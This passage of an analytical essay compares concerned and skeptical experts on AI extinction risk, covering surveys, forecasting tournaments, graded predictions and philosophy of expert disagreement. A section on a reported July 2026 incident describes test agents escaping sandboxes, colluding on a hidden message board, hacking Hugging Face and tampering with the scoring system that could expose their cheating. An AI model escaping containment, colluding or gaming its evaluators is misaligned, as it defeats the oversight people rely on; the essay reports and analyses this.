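| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
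| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

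Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could turn them off and that others exaggerated the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect AIs to have drives for self-preservation and to think that researchers should be concerned.

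These are clusters of beliefs, not two separate groups of people. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. That combination is sensible, because someone could think that a 10% estimate is too high and that a 1% risk is still worth worrying about.

The safety researchers stand out in the table, but they were too few and too similar in background to represent safety researchers as a whole. They made up about 9% of the sample, which would be ten of the 111 people. All their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.86 is 13 ÷ 7, and 4.71 is 33 ÷ 7), so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Most came from the same fellowship, so they had probably heard the same arguments from the same people.

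### Does knowledge cause concern, or concern cause study?

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety literature. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

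The relationship is real but weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in that belief. The seven safety researchers may also have affected some of the other results. If about 26 respondents knew scalable oversight, roughly four of them agreed about the off switch. None of the safety researchers agreed, since their average response was 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, the share without them is four out of 19, or 21%, which is closer to the 41% for everyone else.

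A bigger problem is that the cause could run the other way. People who find the basic argument convincing have a good reason to read more about it, while those who find it silly do not. Imagine 100 researchers who each hear a two-minute version of the case for concern. It convinces 40 and leaves 60 unconvinced. Half of the convinced researchers go on to study the subject, but only a tenth of the unconvinced do:

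| | Study the subject | Do not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convinced | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Unconvinced | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

A survey would then find that 77% of those who know the literature are concerned (20 of 26), compared with 27% of those who don't (20 of 74). This gap wouldn't show that knowledge makes people concerned, because nobody in the example changed their mind because of anything they read. Similarly, astrologers know far more astrology than astronomers do and are much more likely to believe in it, but it would be rash to conclude that astronomers are skeptical because they haven't studied astrology.

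Field measured familiarity and belief in the same people at about the same time, so his figures fit both explanations equally well. To separate them, someone would have to follow researchers for years to see whether familiarity or belief came first, or randomly assign some of them to study the subject seriously. The terminology questions are also an imperfect measure of understanding, because someone can understand an argument without knowing its name. 51% of Field's respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although most had little or no familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence". Knowing the jargon may partly reflect time spent around the AI safety community.

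In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic near-future scenario, or a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments to be persuaded, though five minutes of reading is very little exposure.

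A longer event had more effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and the event's speaker, Nate Soares, compares the answers of 89 people before and after an hour of talk, discussion and questions. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the event, though, people's familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to how worried they were.

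So hearing the case can make newcomers more worried, at least that evening. AI researchers might not respond the same way. These newcomers chose to attend a talk by a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have given a higher number to be polite.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk is a poor explanation for the best-known skeptics' views. LeCun debated instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019, Sutton had read the main books on the subject, and Ng sought out people who disagreed with him.

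### Eight weeks of argument

The best test of whether more exposure to the arguments would produce agreement was a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was not enough to absorb them.

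The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. They were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider EA community.

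The skeptics read a long series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. The unusually strict definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI that took permanent control of a large human population would not count.

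| | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of estimates, after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in the medians overstates how much participants persuaded one another. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI since GPT-4's release. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typo.

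The disagreement does not seem to have come from misunderstanding. At the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The skeptics understood that alignment might be very hard and that competition might make companies careless. They still thought that too many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is difficult, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Hostility played no obvious part either, since seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and only one was dissatisfied.

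This is fairly strong evidence that ignorance of the arguments did not explain these people's skepticism. It is weaker evidence about LeCun or Mitchell, because most of the skeptics were forecasters, not AI researchers, and the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly. Modest results are also common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers asked participants in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

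### What would change their minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median skeptic thought there was a 1% chance of this and the median concerned participant 25%. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer should narrow the gap to about 21.5 points. This is only about 5% of the disagreement. (Several answers together might do more, but nobody asked about combinations.)

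Part of the reason is mathematical. People with consistent beliefs cannot expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average, because they would already have raised it. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%, and let *q* be the chance that some discovery will raise this to at least 1%. Since the estimate cannot fall below zero, *q* × 1% cannot be more than 0.1%, so *q* is at most 10%. A skeptic this confident has to expect most discoveries to make little difference.

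The two sides were much closer on some questions than on their headline estimates. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group. Evidently, any doubts these skeptics shared with LeCun and Mitchell did not lead them to rule out powerful AI this century. The skeptics gave a median 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the skeptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045.

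The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, and they were more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. People with these general habits of thought will apply them to many arguments about AI. Ten skeptics who all distrust long theoretical arguments may therefore provide less evidence than ten who reached their doubts independently.

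The participants were surprisingly explicit about relying on their own side. For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters as a group came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median skeptic's estimate would stay the same.

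Rosenberg and colleagues think people follow their peers mostly because they trust them to have noticed something new, not because they want to fit in. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it also lets mistakes spread through a group.

### Hinton, Bengio and their shared background

The views of concerned experts have common causes too. Hinton and Bengio are often cited as if they had reached their views independently, yet they belong to one small research tradition. LeCun worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s, and he and Bengio were later colleagues at Bell Labs. All three spent decades developing neural networks when most of the field preferred other methods.

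The three of them share that background but disagree about existential risk, so it does not determine what people think about the subject. Jordan's former students and colleagues are divided as well. He supervised Ng's doctorate, and both now call the warnings "science fiction". But Bengio, who takes the warnings seriously, also worked with Jordan as a young researcher.

LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio does not make the two of them independent of each other. People can take the same premise from their training and still draw different conclusions. All three expect machines to match people eventually, and researchers who bet their careers on neural networks may be inclined to overestimate what the networks can become. If they are wrong about this, the danger is smaller than Hinton and Bengio think, and LeCun's dissent would not correct the error because he shares it.

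Hinton and Bengio also rely on a shared theory, much as LeCun and Mitchell rely on one of their own. Hinton's warning about dangerous subgoals is a version of the argument from instrumental convergence, and Bengio's warning about machines with "preservation goals" is closely related. A flaw in that argument would weaken both men's cases, but it would not undermine all of Bengio's, because he also fears that people will deliberately give powerful AI malicious instructions.

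Even the charge of ignorance applies to both sides. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew more about alignment than the other experts but less about some of the harder ideas in machine learning, including Markov random fields. The group had only about seven people, so this could easily be chance. But anyone who uses the survey to argue that skeptics haven't studied safety should accept that it also slightly supports the skeptics' complaint that people warning about AI don't know enough about how it works.

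## Whose predictions about AI have held up better?

Experts who share a bias can still be right, and one way to find out is to check their predictions. Skeptics and concerned experts have both made public predictions about AI for years, but nearly all the ones that can be checked so far are about what AI would be able to do by a certain date. Someone could predict that well and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

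### Eleven dated predictions

The table below covers only claims with a date and a checkable outcome, made by people whose views on AI risk are well known. Each side has at least one success and one failure. The claims are not a random sample, because people repeat a famous expert's worst forecast for years and forget the dull ones that came true, so the number of correct predictions on each side means very little.

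| Who | Side | When | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | Skeptic | January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year |
| LeCun and Jacob Browning | Skeptic | August 2022 | A system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence" | Disputed |
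| Marcus | Skeptic | 2024 | Methods that rely on verifying answers will help mathematics more than other fields | Right so far |
| Marcus | Skeptic | January 2025 | AGI will not arrive in 2025 | Right |
| Marcus | Skeptic | July 2025 or later | Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI's coming success in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| Narayanan, Kapoor and the "AI 2027" forecasters | Both | November 2025 | In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Wrong within a year, if mathematics counts |
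| Hinton | Concerned | 2016 | Deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them | Wrong about the job |
| Hinton | Concerned | 2018 | AI handles language better if nobody builds linguistic knowledge into it | Right |
| Hinton and Bengio | Concerned | 2023 | AI will probably be smarter than people in about 5 to 20 years | Open |
| Amodei | Concerned | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code before the end of 2025 | Missed the deadline |
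| The "AI 2027" forecasters | Concerned | April 2025 | A detailed timetable for AI progress from 2025 to 2027 | Roughly right, but too fast |

Skeptics' favorite example is Hinton's forecast about radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton admits he was wrong about jobs. But Hinton also predicted that AI would get better than people at reading scans, and on benchmarks it eventually did. His bigger mistake was predicting that hospitals would then stop needing radiologists, who are still in short supply. He misjudged how quickly hospitals would change, which is the kind of mistake Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

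Hinton's better prediction is much less famous. He said in a 2018 lecture that a language system works much better if it starts with no linguistic knowledge and acquires it. Robert Wright, who describes the prediction in a book extract (Fortune, 2026), had assumed in 1983 that people would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Strictly speaking, Hinton was describing results that researchers already had, but today's chatbots, which learn the way he described, have confirmed his point on a far larger scale.

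The skeptics listed here tended to err by underestimating how fast AI would progress, while Hinton and Amodei tended to err by expecting changes too soon. LeCun's remark about the table, made to the podcaster Lex Fridman, is probably the worst miss, because he said "never" and chatbots could answer such questions by the following year.

Some of the predictions were also much easier than others. Marcus deserves only modest credit for ruling out AGI in 2025, because hardly any researcher expected it, although Elon Musk did predict that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Of the 12 forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger, five had a verdict by August 2026. Only the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. That 20% hit rate is weak evidence that AI is overhyped, because the site deliberately collects the loudest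 predictions, which are usually bold and have short deadlines.

### How Benjamin Todd scored the forecasters

A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite impression. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of progress with what several groups had expected.

| Group | Todd's verdict | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters and the general public | Much too slow | Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July |
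| AI experts | Better, but still too slow | In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so in 2026 |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too fast | What they expected in six months took between six and 18 |
| The "AI 2027" forecasters | Slightly too fast, and among the most accurate | Progress has run at 70 to 90% of their pace, though they were too low on revenue |
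| Todd himself | Too slow | He expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September |

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, and chose which forecasts to include. He does criticise his own forecasting, though, calling the 7% chance he had given AI of solving a famous open problem by December 2027 "woefully off".

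One of Todd's explanations is mathematical. Suppose a system's benchmark score doubles every year, starting from 2%. After one year it is 4%, and a forecaster who expects another two points each year will predict a score of 10% after three more years. The actual score will be 32%. Todd says he did not fully appreciate this when he made his earlier forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives similar evidence. The median expert surveyed expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

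But not all forecasters underestimated progress. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on simple computer tasks. This group was forecasting only about a year ahead, which probably helped. Even so, Todd's August 2025 forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the figure this group had already given for the end of 2025.

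Todd's groups only partly overlap with skeptics and concerned experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a much lower chance of extinction than AI experts did, and they are also the group that most underestimated recent progress. If they thought the risk was low because they expected slow progress, they should now raise their estimates. But the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who were mostly superforecasters, already expected AI to outperform people in nearly all intellectual work by 2100 and had other reasons for thinking extinction unlikely.

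People who expected AI to affect the economy slowly have made better predictions. Todd and most other forecasters thought AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says it has not. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which depends more on technology spreading slowly than on it improving slowly.

The "AI 2027" forecasters have also graded their own predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%. Nobody can yet grade the part of the scenario that matters most for existential risk, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the pace, that period would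 run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power slows, as they expect.

### The Riemann hypothesis

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached as much as 27 hours, mostly on software tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at a stricter 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, according to Todd, and it did so in April.

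On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. In its simplest version, it is the claim that the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what you would get by selecting each whole number *x* at random with probability 1/ln *x*. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed the result the next day.

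Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at dinner the night before whether a proof was still several years away. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that only a week earlier forecasters had been expecting one in 2035.

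Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people had misinterpreted it. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have managed without him. They also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which hundreds of people had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus therefore compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, much as Mitchell had done with an earlier result. (He also complained that it ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge admitted the next day that this figure was a joke, and that the real length was about 60,000.)

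Marcus is right that one proof does not show that AGI has arrived. He also predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. That prediction is a little hard to reconcile with his calling Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". He seems to have foreseen which field would benefit most but greatly underestimated how much.

Yudkowsky starts from the same observation about verification but draws a much more worrying conclusion. He thinks the methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. I find this more persuasive than the comparison with chess. It is easy to check whether a program passes its tests, whether a new training method lowers a model's error, and whether an attempt to break into a computer works, and these are some of the fields where concerned experts most fear rapid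 progress. Being bad at negotiating contracts would limit AI's effect on the economy, but it would do little to stop AI from improving itself.

### Has LeCun's claim about language failed?

In August 2022, Browning and LeCun argued in *AI and the limits of language* that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. Because this prediction has no deadline, it can be proven wrong but never confirmed. Whether it has already been proven wrong depends on what "approximate human intelligence" and "language alone" mean.

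Today's leading systems learn from much more than predicting text. According to The Yale Review, companies also train a model on conversations and on following instructions, and they employ thousands of people to compare its answers and pick the best, then use those choices to train it further. Mitchell concludes that ChatGPT and its rivals are "not simply language models". Developers also train models on images and on problems whose answers a computer can check, rewarding successful attempts.

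Read strictly, the claim does not apply to these systems. Showing that something works in combination with something else doesn't refute the claim that it is not enough on its own.

On the strict reading, though, the claim covers only a kind of system that the leading companies no longer build, so it offers no reassurance about their current systems. LeCun also uses the claim more broadly. In January 2026 he was still saying that LLMs would never reach humanlike intelligence, and he was referring to the LLMs that companies now build.

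On the broad reading, the claim looks somewhat doubtful. In May 2026 LeCun said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", as Capacity reports. By October, according to 박, he was saying that AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the following month. But no AI comes close to a person's ability to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make dinner, so LeCun can still reasonably say that these systems do not approximate human intelligence as a whole.

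LeCun was right that predicting text would not be enough, because a lot of the recent progress has come from practice and feedback. But he thought models needed experience of the physical world, like a child's. They became superhuman at mathematics without it, using feedback from a proof checker, which only checks whether a string of symbols is correct. He may still be right that robots need physical experience.

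His remark about the table is a cleaner test, because he named one specific thing that he said text could never teach. It is very unlikely that anybody taught chatbots about pushing tables in the later stages of training, so they probably did learn it from text.

Specific examples of what AI can't do often go out of date quickly. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between Narayanan and Mitchell, includes a note that a new image-generation technique had already overcome one of the failures they discuss. The note adds that their real subject was the broader issue of AI's lack of context. That is fair, since a general claim can still be true when one example fails, but it isn't clear what would count as evidence against the claim if the failure of every example would not.

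### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), about 700 of them found a way to communicate and coordinate, and they hacked Hugging Face over several days.

LeCun blames the people who set up the test. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI ran them in closed environments called sandboxes, which he described as "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable" and thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

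METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the agents. Two METR researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports their main findings. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board while trying to do well on a test. Once they had the answers, they tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key, then search for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it. She called relying on better security alone a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they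 have the same motives they will look hard for new holes.

LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have stopped these particular agents. His remark that they did as they were told is much less reassuring, since presumably nobody asked them to tamper with the scoring. If they did it because it would raise their score, they were reasoning rather like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. LeCun's 2019 argument that nobody would leave the brakes off a car also looks weaker. These agents were not superintelligent, but by his own account one of the world's leading AI companies had given them very poor safeguards.

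The incident fits his comparison with jet engines somewhat better. A system failed before it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate, much as an airline might after a crash. But OpenAI has said its teams noticed agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May. Engineers can learn from small failures only if they act on them, and two months of warning were not enough to prevent this incident.

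METR's findings have their own weaknesses. Three people could not read all those messages in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, including one that had taken part in the hack. They don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm this. They also looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. Even if they are right about the motives, wanting a high score is very different from wanting to get rid of people. The incident shows that current agents will take drastic and unwanted steps towards a goal, but not that they seek power or survival for its own sake. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require that they do.

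### What does a record on capabilities show about risk?

Some arguments against existential risk depend on AI staying limited, and these have lost a lot of their force. They include LeCun's claim that LLMs are too weak to take over and the Brookings commentary's claim that there is plenty of time, which was based on how poor AI agents were in mid-2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander recalls critics saying that the danger was real only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, scale AI up a thousand times and get rid of its hallucinations. Companies then got the billions by ordinary means.

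Skeptics who call the risk remote have the most to reconsider. Even the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's June survey, whose median date was 2050, answered in April and May, before most of the year's big results in mathematics.

LeCun also claims that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate and that engineers will build in guardrails, while Ng expects other AI systems to stop a rogue one. These arguments about control depend on how very capable systems would behave and whether people could correct them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hardly any evidence about either, because an AI could prove every theorem it was given and still switch off when asked.

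The same limit applies to concerned experts. Fast progress makes it more urgent to check Hinton's warning about dangerous subgoals, which Ma reported, but it doesn't make the warning true. Someone who had correctly predicted every benchmark score since 2020 would deserve some trust about when powerful AI will arrive, but much less about whether it will be friendly.

Nobody has scored a forecast of extinction, and humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence about which forecasts are good. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI over the next 75 years and another gives 0.1%, and both spread the risk evenly. The first gives humanity about a 99.87% chance of surviving any given year and the second about 99.999%, so another year of survival is almost exactly what both predicted.

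If people went extinct, nobody would be left to confirm the forecast. A forecast with a deadline can lose credibility if people survive past it, but usually not much. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If his figure were 15%, he would think it 85% likely that people will still be alive in 2036, so their survival would count only slightly against his forecast.

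## How should a reader weigh concerned experts against skeptical ones?

A reader who cannot judge the technical arguments still has to decide how far to trust Hinton and how far to trust LeCun. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
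2. How many other experts agree with them
3. What other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
4. Their interests and biases
5. Their track records

Qualifications don't help a reader choose between Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award. Their arguments are also hard to judge, because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't check them. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and Goldman thinks this is a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He trusts quick and fluent answers much less, because debaters can practise them. By this test, LeCun's long exchange with Russell is far more useful to a reader than his remark that an AI takeover is science fiction, and Hinton's explanation of dangerous subgoals is more useful than his signature on a one-sentence statement.

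An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about, and the research on drugs and tobacco suggests they can matter a good deal. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious, because a novice's second opinion will have the same bias. For example, a research community might exaggerate its results to attract funding. AI researchers on both sides of this dispute benefit when people think AI is important.

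Track records may be the best test, because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Novices can check predictions about AI's abilities in the same way, and they can now see that LeCun was wrong about the object on the table. But they can't check predictions about whether people can control a superintelligence, at least until somebody builds one.

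### When does a second expert add anything?

Goldman's test of counting how many experts hold each view is tempting but easy to misuse. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are just as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from theirs.

Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim, the ratio for the pair is X's ratio multiplied by Y's:

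- X's ratio = chance that X believes the claim if it is true ÷ chance that X believes it if it is false
- Y's ratio = chance that Y agrees with X if X is right ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if X is wrong

Suppose expert Y agrees with expert X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of the two rates is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. The same is true if Y agrees 40% of the time in both cases, so an expert who often disagrees with X can still add no evidence by agreeing. But if Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right and 40% when X is wrong, the ratio is 2, and Y's agreement is extra evidence that X is right.

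Y can therefore learn an argument from X and still add evidence, provided that Y had a fair chance of spotting any mistake in it. Bengio credits Russell's book with changing his mind about AI risk, but he had also heard LeCun's objections at length and was slow to become alarmed. His opinion is weaker evidence than that of someone who had never heard of Russell, but it is still evidence. Someone who signed the 2023 statement because Hinton had signed it, or who believes in the comparison with jet engines because LeCun made it, is much more like the guru's followers.

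A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and depend less on one another. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists. Similarly, researchers who put the risk of extinction near zero are a minority of the field, but this doesn't settle whether they are right.

### Which experts know about extinction?

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls experts trespassers when they pass judgement on questions outside their own field. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat diseases and cure colds, but medical researchers found that they could not. According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Pauling had both in chemistry but not in medicine.

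Many questions require evidence or skills from several fields. One of Ballantyne's examples is what killed the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will wipe out humanity involves at least as wide a mix of fields.

| Part of the question | Who knows most about it |
| --- | --- |
| Can AI become far more capable than people, and how soon? | Machine-learning researchers |
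| Would such a system have aims that nobody intended? | Machine-learning researchers, especially those who work on alignment |
| Would companies and governments notice in time and stop it? | Computer-security specialists, economists, political scientists |
| Could it get hold of weapons that kill on a huge scale? | Biologists, military specialists |
| Would anyone survive, and could they recover? | Epidemiologists, ecologists, people who study disasters |
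| What probability do all these answers add up to? | Statisticians, experienced forecasters |

A Turing Award is good evidence that someone can answer the questions about machine learning, but very little evidence that they can answer the other questions about AI risk. Hinton and LeCun are therefore both going beyond their expertise when Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20% and LeCun says he has no concerns at all. Superforecasters are good with probabilities but mostly know less about the technology.

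This affects the two sides somewhat differently. Extinction requires several things to go wrong, so knowledge of one field could be enough to rule it out but not to show that it is likely. If machine-learning researchers knew that AI could never become dangerously capable, they could rule out extinction by AI without consulting epidemiologists. Ballantyne allows for trespassers whose own evidence is conclusive, though he thinks they are rare. LeCun isn't one of them, because he expects machines to match people in every domain. Marcus's doubt that anything could kill everyone might also be enough by itself, but it concerns war and disease, in which he has no special expertise either.

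Trespassers often believe that their skills carry over to the new field, but most of the experiments Ballantyne reviews on this are discouraging. In one, boys who had learned how water bends light did adjust faster than other boys when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth, but the new task was very similar to the old one. In another, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, because adding things up usually worked in mathematics lessons.

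LeCun and Russell may each be making the children's mistake, LeCun by applying the history of jet engines to superintelligence and Russell by applying the mathematics of reward. Both methods work well on the problems they came from, but LeCun and Russell disagree about whether controlling a superintelligence is like those problems.

Ballantyne advises experts to learn the other fields, work with people who know them, or stick to narrower questions. An AI researcher could claim only that people could not switch off a system if it had certain aims and abilities. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only when trespassers have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A reader can check for this. By this standard, Ng did well when he called for government bodies to estimate the probability of each step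 towards a catastrophe, while an expert who gives an interviewer a round number without mentioning anyone else's work does badly.

### Should equals who disagree move towards each other?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement describes the "equal weight view", which says people should give the opinion of a peer, someone in an equally good position to judge, as much weight as their own. On this view, if one peer gives a claim a probability of 70% and the other 30%, and they have nothing else to go on, both should move to 50%. The standard argument for the view is an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. It seems obvious that both should become much less confident.

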